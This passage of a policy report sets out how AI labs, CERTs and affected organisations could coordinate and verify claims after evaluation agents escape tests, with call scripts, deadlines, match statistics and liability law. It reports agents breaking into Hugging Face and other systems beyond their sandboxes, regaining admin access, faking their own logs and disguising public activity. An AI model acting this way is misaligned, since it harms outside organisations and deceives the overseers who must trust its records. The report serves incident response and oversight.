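A laboratory's call to a stranger might begin: "I work in security at Example Lab. An AI agent we were testing got into one of your servers early on Saturday, without your permission. We have stopped it. To check that this call is genuine, please find our number on our website, ring it and quote case 4471."

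The caller should then explain what the organisation needs to do first, such as replacing a particular access key and keeping its logs. Technical staff can get the full list of indicators in writing afterwards. The caller should not ask anyone to open a link, install a program or give a password, because a fraudster would ask for the same things.

When an organisation calls a laboratory, the duty officer may find that none of the penetration tester's three answers fits, because the agent used the laboratory's model in somebody else's test, as in the UK AI Security Institute's case. The duty officer should then say so, call the evaluator and connect it with the organisation.

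#### Checking who is calling

Both sides have reason to doubt a caller's identity. A criminal could pose as a laboratory to persuade a company that an ongoing theft is a harmless test. A competitor or journalist could pose as a victim to learn what a laboratory is testing. Caller ID and email sender addresses are easy to fake, and an intruder in a company's mail system can write from a genuine address.

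The simplest check is to hang up and ring back on a number from an independent source, such as a contract, a printed directory or an earlier version of the website. The person who answers confirms the case number and transfers the call. A number supplied by the caller would have the same weakness as the authorisation letter in Iowa.

If neither side has a reliable number for the other, someone who knows both, such as a hosting company or a CERT, can introduce them. Once connected, they should agree by telephone, not email, on a random phrase to identify themselves in later calls.

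A successful callback shows that the person works for the laboratory, but both sides need to provide evidence to establish whether the laboratory's agent caused the intrusion.

#### Deadlines

| When an organisation calls a laboratory | Time from the call |
|---|---|
| Somebody who can search the evaluation records takes the details | 15 minutes |
| The laboratory pauses every run that could match | 30 minutes |
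| It gives its first answer, which may be "unknown" | 1 hour |
| It reports the result of a full search | 24 hours |

| When a laboratory finds that its agent reached an outsider | Time from the finding |
|---|---|
| It makes its first call | 1 hour |
| It has tried every published contact and the hosting company | 4 hours |
| It asks a neutral body for help if nobody has answered | 24 hours |
| It sends the organisation a written account | 7 days |

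Some of these times have precedents. MITRE's exercise manual gives red teams 30 minutes, and OpenAI's alert responders get the same. Anthropic's first search took about a day, and Hugging Face published its timeline a week after comparing traces with OpenAI.

Under these deadlines, Anthropic would have made its first calls on Friday 24 July instead of the following Monday.

Calling the line, like querying a registry, has to become a routine step in responding to any intrusion that looks automated, or victims who don't suspect a laboratory will never use it. If calling became routine, laboratories would get many calls about ordinary criminals. They could keep the workload manageable by asking each caller for a time window and at least one specific trace, which software can search for before a person gets involved.

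A laboratory's lawyers may worry that saying "that agent was ours" admits liability. The duty officer can confirm that a run contacted a system without discussing fault, and the laboratory can settle the wording before any incident. A small evaluator that cannot staff a hotline all week could pay a security company to answer it, provided the company can pause the evaluator's runs.

### What laboratories have promised one another

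#### The Frontier Model Forum

The main agreement between laboratories comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* compromise the safety, security or intended working of an advanced model. One example is a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards.
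- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to such models or to manipulate them. Members can share indicators of these attacks.
- *Capabilities of concern* could cause large-scale harm to society. Examples include offensive hacking and the ability of a model to act autonomously.

A live intrusion by a member's own agent does not fit these categories well. The definition of threats covers attacks on AI models, but in July 2026 the models carried out the attack. OpenAI could have reported the flaws its agents used if those flaws also weakened the safeguards around a model. It could most easily have shared the incident as evidence of a capability of concern, since the incident involved hacking and autonomy. Other laboratories could have learned from that, but the agreement would not have required OpenAI to share anything, or to do so quickly.

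Hugging Face would not have received the information in any case, because it is not a participant, and neither is PyPI or the open-source maintainer who encountered the British institute's agent. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, announced a plan to include companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of advanced AI. If Hugging Face had joined by July, it could have tried to circulate the intruder's traces as a threat, on the grounds that its platform hosts models. OpenAI might then have recognised its own server's hostname.

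The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities. Information sharing is continuous and helps everyone to learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority. Incident response happens in real time, and the developer's own staff do most of it. The agreement covers information sharing. Members may use what they learn to prepare their response plans, but the agreement doesn't set up a channel for use during an incident.

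The brief also warns that a company able to receive reports may be unable to act on them. It recommends naming staff, rehearsing escalation and establishing relationships with outside parties before an incident. Two months later, OpenAI and Hugging Face had a customer relationship but no agreed way to compare evidence of an attack.

#### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. Its text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) describes rapid alert systems as "essential" for preventing a crisis from spreading. These systems would build on existing arrangements for responding to cyber incidents.

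The commitment is weaker for particular incidents. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. They did not create an alert system, name contacts or set a deadline.

The text mentions alerts between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. It would therefore cover a warning from OpenAI to Hugging Face, both of which signed. The list does not include freight companies or open-source volunteers, although most organisations an agent might reach are not AI companies.

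The list of signatories changed within a day. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The Dutch version of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI:

| | Signatories in the Dutch version |
|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
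| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn |

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta were among the laboratories that most needed a contact rule, because their models, too, had reached real companies during tests. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

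#### Newer commitments

Google and Meta joined a separate White House accord in September 2026, together with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the six companies accepted deadlines for five steps. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

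None of the five steps requires a laboratory to notify affected organisations or answer their calls. The accord is voluntary, and Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. The six could write a contact rule into the minimum standards due in January, which would bring Google and Meta under the same rule as OpenAI and Anthropic.

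## How computer emergency response teams connect two halves of an incident

A contact rule helps a victim only if the victim knows which laboratory to call. If the victim doesn't know, a computer emergency response team (CERT) can ask on its behalf. CERTs receive reports from organisations that may never have heard of each other, and put them in touch when they seem to be dealing with the same intruder.

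Companies, universities and governments run computer emergency response teams (CERTs), and many countries have designated one as their national CERT. These teams can be useful even when the laboratory and the affected organisation can contact each other directly. A freight company that gets a call from an unfamiliar laboratory can ask the national CERT whether the caller is genuine. A hospital may want to find out whose agent entered its network without revealing to half a dozen AI companies that it was breached. The CERT can send those companies the intruder's traces without naming the hospital.

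### The worm of 1988

The first CERT was set up in response to an experiment that got out of control. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, on the early internet. It was supposed to limit how many copies ran on each machine, but the limit worked badly, and overloaded computers slowed down. The worm hit about 6,000 machines, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015).

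At 3:34 the next morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning on Morris's behalf, with an apology and three steps for stopping the worm. The warning did almost no good. Many sites had switched off their email because the worm spread partly through email software. A machine that should have forwarded the warning held it for about 20 hours, and it took roughly six more hours to reach one of MIT's main networks. By then, programmers at several universities had largely worked out how to stop the worm themselves.

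Those who did see the warning had little reason to trust it, because Sudduth had posted it anonymously under a false address. He later explained that he had not wanted to answer questions about how he knew. A NASA employee's warning an hour earlier had at least included a telephone number. If a neutral team had existed, Sudduth could have spoken to it in confidence, and its staff could have checked the three steps and telephoned the affected sites.

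The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) recounts how an informal network of users and administrators dealt with the Morris worm of 1988. Twelve days after the worm's release, an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, agreed with the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to start a response team there. DARPA (1988) announced that the team would build a network of contacts among technical experts, site managers, companies and investigators, because no single organisation could keep all the necessary expertise in-house. The team's coordination centre is now called CERT/CC.

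The communication problem of 1988 could easily recur. OpenAI reported that by 12 July its agents held working access tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. If staff had discussed the intrusion there, the agents might have been able to read their plans. A CERT therefore needs a telephone line as well as a web form.

### What a coordinator does

CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software flaws since it began. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the coordinator as a "relay or information broker" between the people who find a flaw and the companies that have to fix it. People turn to a coordinator because they are inexperienced, lack the time to follow up, or have to deal with many companies at once. A coordinator can also calm a dispute, for example over whether a reported flaw is real. CERT/CC's *What is Coordination?* invites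 people who want to remain anonymous to ask for help, and suggests using a pseudonym and a throwaway email account.

In its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), FIRST, the association of response teams, recommends using a coordinator, particularly when there are many parties or one of them is hard to reach. Everyone should acknowledge each message, and nobody should depend on a single contact or channel. If several coordinators take part, they should choose one to lead. Otherwise, three CERTs might send a laboratory the same question under three case numbers, and each might get a different answer.

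These rules also suit an intrusion by an unknown agent, but there is less time to act. A company may need weeks to fix a flaw, while an agent can do serious damage in an afternoon. CERT/CC also warns that coordinators have limited capacity and must choose which cases to take. A CERT that handled AI incidents would need to put active intrusions ahead of its ordinary cases.

### A relayed case

Suppose a freight company discovers on a Saturday that an intruder has been in its file server. The intruder left behind a script containing the server name pkg-7.rnet.example, which the company's staff don't recognise and which isn't listed in any public directory. The company, the named server and the laboratory that runs it are invented.

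#### Report and indicators

The company calls its national CERT, gives the times of the first and last activity it has seen, and says that the intruder may still be active. The CERT's analyst acknowledges the report and opens a case.

The analyst then looks for traces that another organisation could recognise and keeps three indicators: the unfamiliar server name, the name of an account that the intruder created, and the fingerprint of an access key found in the script. The company's own server names and a shared cloud address are no use for this.

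#### Sharing limits

Before the CERT asks anyone about these indicators, the company decides who may see them. Security teams use a set of standard labels for this, defined in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*:

| Label | Who may receive the information | Effect on the freight company's case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The analyst cannot ask anyone else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The CERT can search only its own records |
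| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | The CERT can ask laboratories that it serves |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Security teams everywhere can look for a match |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The CERT can publish the indicators |

For a national CERT, "clients" includes the organisations in its country that it serves, so a laboratory abroad would normally fall outside TLP:AMBER. Information marked TLP:GREEN would reach more people who could help, but also more who could leak the indicators or guess the victim's identity.

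The company chooses TLP:AMBER and gives the CERT written permission to show the three indicators to foreign CERTs and AI laboratories. The protocol requires the source's explicit permission to share information more widely than its label allows. The CERT should ask for this permission during the first call, because the person who can grant it may be asleep when it is needed.

The company also asks to stay unnamed. Luxembourg's response team, CIRCL, handles such a request by adding a second tag that applies the Chatham House Rule, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*. Under this rule, recipients may use the information but may not reveal who supplied it.

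#### Query and match

The CERT could put the indicators in an email, but each recipient would then have to copy them into a search tool by hand. STIX is a common format that security software can read directly. In STIX, a pattern that matches the server name looks like this:

```
[domain-name:value = 'pkg-7.rnet.example']
```

Many response teams store and exchange such records on a platform called MISP. It compares each new indicator with those already stored and flags identical ones. If another victim has reported the same server name, the CERT will see the link at once.

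A search on MISP would probably not find the laboratory, though. Teams upload the traces of attackers, and a laboratory has no reason to list its own package server as a threat. The CERT therefore also has to ask the laboratories' duty contacts to run the query on their own records. Laboratories and victims that don't want to reveal their lists could use private matching instead.

One laboratory finds the server name in its inventory and the account name in a transcript. It pauses the evaluation and gives the CERT the times of the run.

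#### Introduction and joint timeline

The CERT asks the freight company whether it is now willing to speak to the laboratory. If so, the CERT gives each side a telephone number it has already checked. If not, the CERT carries messages between them, which is slower but still lets the company learn whose test it was, whether the test has stopped and what the agent took.

The two sides then combine their records, with all times in universal time:

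| Time on Saturday | Company's log | Laboratory's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 02:17 | Someone logs in to the file server | The agent uses a password it found online |
| 02:31 | No entry | The agent copies a customer list |
| 03:05 | A large transfer leaves the server | The agent sends the list to a public paste service |
| 05:10 | Someone logs in again | No entry |

The transcript shows what left the server and where it went. The login at 05:10 is more worrying because it does not appear in the transcript. It could have come from another run of the same evaluation, or from a criminal who found the same password. The company should keep investigating it as a real attack, and the laboratory should search its other runs for the login.

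### Who held the evidence in 2026

There is no sign that a CERT connected the two sides in any of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face directly, and AISI went to GitHub. Several other companies were in a position to see part of what happened in July:

| Organisation | What it could have known |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The intruder's actions, the name of OpenAI's package server, and the outside storage account |
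| Organization 1 | Activity in that storage account from 9 to 13 July |
| Modal's customer | Connections to its application, which an agent used to reach Hugging Face |
| A screenshot service and a service for testing web requests | Requests that the agents relayed through OpenAI's package server |
| JFrog, which makes the package server's software | OpenAI's report of 6 July about a flaw in the software |

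JFrog got OpenAI's report of the flaw ten days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. A CERT that had received both that report and the server name from Hugging Face's investigation would have had good reason to ask OpenAI what was happening. It might still have missed the link, because someone can report a flaw without mentioning that anyone has used it.

In the British case, GitHub had the best evidence of what was happening. One agent had left public messages there offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. AISI reported that the agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. An investigator who read those messages could have inferred that an AI agent was responsible and that somebody had set it a task. That would have given the investigator a reason to ask AI developers and evaluators about it, which a false name alone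 did not.

GitHub did part of a CERT's job when it helped AISI notify users. But a platform can reach only its own users, and AISI's agent also sent messages and files to real people through an online file-transfer service.

In the PyPI incident, the package registry had a record of the upload, and the security company had a copy of the malicious package. A CERT could have compared the two and established that both organisations had dealt with the same intruder. To find out who had sent it, the CERT would have needed to contact Anthropic or its contractor Irregular.

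### Agencies and sharing centres for AI

National cyber agencies are known mainly for the advice they gave after the incidents. In its report, AISI directed organisations to guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and to the centre's free Early Warning service, which alerts subscribers to signs of attack on their networks. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency led work on voluntary guidance for AI developers in October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. This guidance may prevent escapes, but an organisation hit by an agent also needs someone it can ask whether the incident was a test.

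CISA would be an obvious choice to relay such questions, but it was missing from the White House's new AI task force. Experts were concerned that the task force could therefore struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

The United States has also planned an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. An ISAC is a non-government body that collects and distributes security information for companies in a particular field. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told three government offices to set up the AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). In February 2026 a CISA official could not give a completion date and described an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

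Other plans followed in the summer. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for an AI threat fusion centre on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's disclosure. In the same week, the White House announced a coordination group for AI developers and essential services. The group is meant to share information about software flaws found by AI systems, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

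The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the closest match to the 2026 incidents. An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed it on 4 August. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the draft includes confidential reporting of incidents and near misses, timely notice to affected organisations, and independent governance that no single company could control. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that the usual process for software flaws does not fit AI agents, since there may be nothing to patch when a model uses access it should not have had.

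| Body or plan | Status when last reported | Stated subject | Does it cover escaped tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook, January 2025 | Published | Incidents and flaws associated with AI systems | Probably, if a partner chooses to report one |
| AI-ISAC | Under discussion, February 2026 | AI security threats | Unclear |
| US coordination group | Set up, July 2026 | Software flaws found by AI | Not in its stated purpose |
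| SAFE | Draft, August 2026 | AI security incidents and near misses | Yes, as drafted |

The playbook in the table is a voluntary guide for companies and agencies that already work with CISA. A small company with an unknown intruder is unlikely to be one of them. CISA (2025) says the playbook also explains what the agency does with the information it receives.

None of the four explicitly mentions incidents caused by tests. SAFE's draft would cover them, but it is mainly about learning from incidents afterwards and includes no round-the-clock query service. An ordinary CERT needs no special mandate to handle them, because it takes reports of intrusions whatever their cause. Giving existing CERTs a list of the laboratories' duty contacts would probably help sooner than waiting for a new centre.

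### Whether a middleman helps

A relay adds at least two handovers, and nobody has measured how long they take for an AI incident. CERT/CC's chapter on coordinators sets no response times. Suppose Hugging Face had sent the server name to a CERT on 16 July. If the CERT had taken a day to circulate it and OpenAI another day to find it, the two companies would have recognised the incident on 18 July, two days earlier than they did. Any relay that took less than four days would have been faster than what happened.

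When an operator already knows which organisation its agent has reached, going through a CERT can only slow things down. AISI, for example, did not need one to find GitHub. An organisation can avoid most of the delay by reporting to a CERT and trying direct contact at the same time, provided it tells the CERT and the direct contact about each other.

Companies may also be afraid to report to any body connected with government. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, who noted that disclosure can bring legal liability, regulatory scrutiny and reputational damage. Competition law can also discourage companies from sharing safety information with each other.

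American law may be making this worse. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a new federal council for sharing threat information lacks the liability protection its predecessor offered. The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was close to expiring when the AI task force met on 12 November to discuss how to encourage reports of AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

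A company can reduce the risk by reporting to a non-government team and withholding its name. CERT/CC is based at a university, but some companies may not consider it independent enough because the government has funded its host institute from the start. Anonymity protects victims better than it protects laboratories. A laboratory that confirms a match has to identify itself at least to the CERT, and it is more likely than the victim to be sued.

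CERTs may also know little about AI. This matters less for the first step, since comparing server names doesn't require knowing how a model works. The difficulty is knowing whom to ask. CERT/CC met a similar problem when it published a warning about a weakness shared by a class of machine-learning systems. The inventors of the training method could not fix the systems already in use, and CERT/CC had no easy way to find out who had built them.

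A government AI institute could advise the CERT, but the institute might be the agent's operator. If a British victim had asked its national CERT for help in July, and the CERT had consulted AISI's evaluation team, the CERT would have been asking the people whose agent was responsible. That would have been an efficient way to find the source, but someone other than AISI should then have judged whether the answer was complete.

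Most AI incidents are also likely to cross borders. AISI, a British body, ran American models that acted on an American platform, and the people affected could have been anywhere. FIRST's rule about choosing a lead coordinator helps, as do the Traffic Light Protocol's labels, which are left untranslated in messages written in other languages. Neither settles whether a CERT should send a victim's traces to the national team of a hostile state. The victim can exclude countries when it sets the sharing limits, but the query may then never reach a laboratory that was testing in one of them.

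## Checking a claim that an attack was a test, and what follows from it

A hotline or a CERT can put an affected organisation in touch with somebody who says the attack was their test. The organisation then has to decide whether to believe them. If it does, it may reopen services, tell the police there is no criminal gang to look for, and rely on that person's account of what the agent took.

### Why the claim needs proof

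An intruder gains time if defenders think the intrusion is a harmless test. The intruder can copy a laboratory's mark into its traffic, or phone the defenders and pose as the laboratory's duty officer. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a law firm's commentary published two days after OpenAI's disclosure, warns that a bad actor could pretend to be acting only to keep systems secure.

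A real laboratory can also mislead the organisation by saying that a test went wrong, because this is less embarrassing than admitting that an employee misused a model or that someone stole one.

The label also affects how a company handles an incident. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated this as misalignment, which means a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks before the company confirmed it.

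### Proof of origin

Proof of origin is evidence that the party claiming an incident did run the activity in question. It does not show that the activity was a test, because a criminal who carried out the break-in could supply the same evidence. The affected organisation therefore has three things to check:

| What the organisation checks | Evidence | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The caller works for the laboratory | A callback to a number from an independent source | A dishonest employee |
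| The laboratory's agent did it | Details that only the source would hold, and a stop on request | Anyone who controls the intruder |
| The agent was in a test | Records from before the intrusion, such as the agent's task and a registry entry | A laboratory that falsifies its records |

Suppose the freight company from the CERT example now has the laboratory on the telephone. They could proceed as follows:

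1. The company picks details that it has told nobody, such as the fingerprint of an access key the intruder took, the exact time of a large transfer, and the name of a file the intruder left behind.
2. The laboratory reads out the matching details from its own records before the company reveals anything.
3. The company compares the two sets, allowing for differences between the clocks.
4. If the intruder is still active, the company asks the laboratory to stop it and watches whether the activity ends.
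5. The laboratory sends the task it gave the agent and the dated records of the run.

The company should not ask for a restart as a further demonstration, since that would be another intrusion.

The company has to disclose some details of the attack to find the laboratory. Each indicator it circulates helps the real operator search its records, but an impostor can repeat it to support a false claim. The company should therefore circulate two or three indicators and keep the rest for checking claims. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July named no addresses or hostnames, which at least left those details available for that purpose.

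Knowing the exact time of a failed command is stronger evidence that a claimant ran the attack than knowing a stolen credential. Credentials can be sold, passed on or posted on public sites, but the time of a failed command has no resale value, so few people other than whoever ran the attack would have a record of it.

When OpenAI and Hugging Face matched two credentials, a hostname and a storage account on 20 July, the intruder had been inactive for a week, so there was nothing left to stop at Hugging Face. A day later, their public accounts still looked inconsistent. The Record reported that Hugging Face described a malicious dataset as the way in, while OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw. OpenAI's later report includes all three. Each company had at first described part of the same attack, so conflicting early accounts are a reason to keep comparing records.

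The agent may also have tampered with the evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that AISI's agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to a METR report cited by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Both sides should therefore rely on records that the agent could not change, such as network logs on a separate machine.

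### How much a match proves

The value of a match depends on how often the same trace appears in attacks that are not tests. Nobody has measured this, so the following calculation uses assumed numbers:

- 1% of the intrusions that organisations investigate come from tests.
- A particular kind of indicator, such as a laboratory's hostname, appears in 60% of test incidents.
- It appears in 0.01% of other incidents.

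If the indicator matches, the chance that the incident is a test is:

0.01 × 0.60 ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.98

The same calculation is easier to follow with a million incidents. The last row assumes that attackers copy the indicator in 5% of incidents that are not tests.

| | Tests | Other incidents | Chance of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| The indicator matches | 6,000 | 99 | About 98% |
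| The indicator does not match | 4,000 | 989,901 | About 0.4% |
| The indicator matches, but attackers copy it | 6,000 | 49,500 | About 11% |

The indicator becomes unreliable if attackers copy it, because real attacks are much more common than tests. Even if attackers copied it in only 0.6% of incidents that were not tests, a match would be as likely to be a real attack as a test.

Laboratories therefore have good reason to sign their marks. An unsigned mark becomes less useful as it becomes better known, because more attackers know what to copy. With signed marks, false matches should remain rare as long as the private key stays secret and the receiver rejects old signatures.

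Proof of origin can also make a mark useful after attackers have copied it. Suppose that a real operator can name the exact times of several secret actions in 90% of cases, while an impostor guesses them correctly once in a thousand. Of the 6,000 real tests in the last row, 5,400 would pass. Even if every attacker who copied the mark also telephoned to claim a test, only about 50 of the 49,500 would pass, so about 99% of the claimants who passed would be telling the truth.

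A search without a match is harder to interpret. It lowers the chance that the incident was a test from 1% to 0.4%, but that figure is low mainly because the starting figure was. The search missed 4,000 of the 10,000 tests. For an intrusion that an AI agent carried out from start to finish, 1% may be far too low a starting figure. If it were 20%, a search without a match would leave a chance of about 9%, which is high enough to keep asking laboratories. If the indicator appeared in 95% of test incidents, the same 20% would fall to about 1%. Wider participation in a registry would therefore make its "no match" answers more useful as well.

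### The response rule

An organisation that finds an unknown intruder should:

1. *Contain the intrusion.* It should cut off the accounts and machines involved without waiting for anyone to call back.
2. *Treat the activity as hostile until it has proof.* A matching mark tells it whom to call, but does not justify leaving the intruder alone.
3. *Keep the evidence.* It should copy logs and disks to a place the intruder cannot reach before rebuilding anything.
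4. *Adjust the response once it has proof.* It can then reopen services sooner and narrow its search, but should still treat any activity the operator cannot explain as hostile.

The main reason for this order is that containment is rarely wasted. Cameron notes in *The five-day gap* that for five days in July, Hugging Face thought it was under criminal attack. Nearly everything it did in response would have been necessary even if it had known from the start that the intruder was an OpenAI agent.

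Even after the 98% match, there is about a 1.6% chance that the intruder is an attacker. If ignoring a real attack would do 50 times as much damage as interrupting a harmless test, the organisation should stand down only when that chance is below 2%, so 1.6% is only just low enough. An escaped agent is not harmless, so the organisation should contain it even when the match is certain.

Organisations may need to keep evidence for a long time. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check which records would still be available after 90 days. Anthropic sent its first notices on 27 July, so an organisation that kept logs for 90 days would by then have deleted the logs of any intrusion before 28 April. Keeping logs for a year, as for registry entries, would be safer.

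### What recognition changes and what it leaves

| | What the operator's confirmation changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder | The operator can stop its runs | Someone else may have used the same way in |
| Credentials | The operator can list those its agents took and delete its copies | The organisation still has to replace them |
| Police | They know whom to ask and can stop looking for an unknown gang | They may still investigate the operator |
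| Data | The operator can say where copies went | The organisation may have to notify customers and regulators |
| Systems | The transcript shows which machines to check first | The organisation still has to repair them and close the hole |

A company often has to report a breach before it can find out that the attack was a test. Under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, it normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal-data breach to tell the regulator. If such a breach took as long to trace as Hugging Face's did, the deadline would pass before the company knew the source. The company must still report the breach if the operator meant no harm, because the people whose data leaked still face a risk.

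A second intruder can also use what the agent left behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI run found key material from the earlier attack on the company's package server and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. An affected organisation should check its own systems for similar key material and accounts, even after the operator has stopped every run.

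Recognition may also bring practical help. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so OpenAI gave the company access to its models without those filters.

### Liability when the intruder is an evaluation agent

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, and it lets people sue over losses caused by a violation. An escaped agent has no authorisation, but the law was written for human intruders, and by August 2026 no court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system breaks in.

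*AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), identifies a provision that might apply. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to give a capable model hacking tasks, turn off its safeguards and leave it a route to the internet.

This argument has a weakness, because the access itself must still be intentional. Cohen and colleagues cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose 1988 worm spread without further direction from him. But Morris released a program that was meant to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI and Anthropic meant their agents to stay in a test environment. The lawyers also cite a 2021 case in which a court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent against Porsche after a software update caused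 unintended damage, but Porsche had sent that update on purpose.

In a more recent case, a US appeals court found on 5 August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim against Perplexity, whose agents had entered private customer accounts. The ruling settles little about tests because, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out, those agents were acting for human users.

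An operator that lets a run continue after an affected organisation has asked it to stop could weaken its legal position, because it will find it harder to argue that the later access was accidental. Either side could therefore use the record of a deconfliction call as evidence.

Negligence may be easier to establish, because it requires a failure to take reasonable care, not an intention to break in. According to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq, OpenAI's decision to disable safeguards in an inadequately contained environment begins to look like such a failure. In AISI's case, the agent had internet access by design. Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate claim there, because GitHub reportedly confirmed that the agent had violated its terms.

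Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover someone who recklessly releases a system that breaks in, because the basic offence requires a person to intend unauthorised access, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm adds that the next laboratory in this position will find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen the danger.

### Reporting laws

The main reporting rules for advanced AI send information to governments. None of the three below requires the developer to tell the affected organisation.

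| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, alongside binding duties in the AI Act |
| Main deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days depending on severity, including 5 days for cybersecurity breaches |
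| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | Within the range above |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Notice to the affected organisation | Not required | Not required | Not required |

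#### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, where catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

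A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the fourth category, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exclusion probably would not have applied.

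SB 53 gives outsiders two possible points of contact. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. When developers release a new model, they must publish a way to contact them. The law does not require them to staff that contact at night or with someone who knows about evaluations.

New York's definition is close to California's, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would therefore probably not qualify in New York either. The act carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. The act exempts universities doing academic research on AI models. It gives affected organisations no new right to sue,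 but leaves their existing rights intact.

#### The European Union

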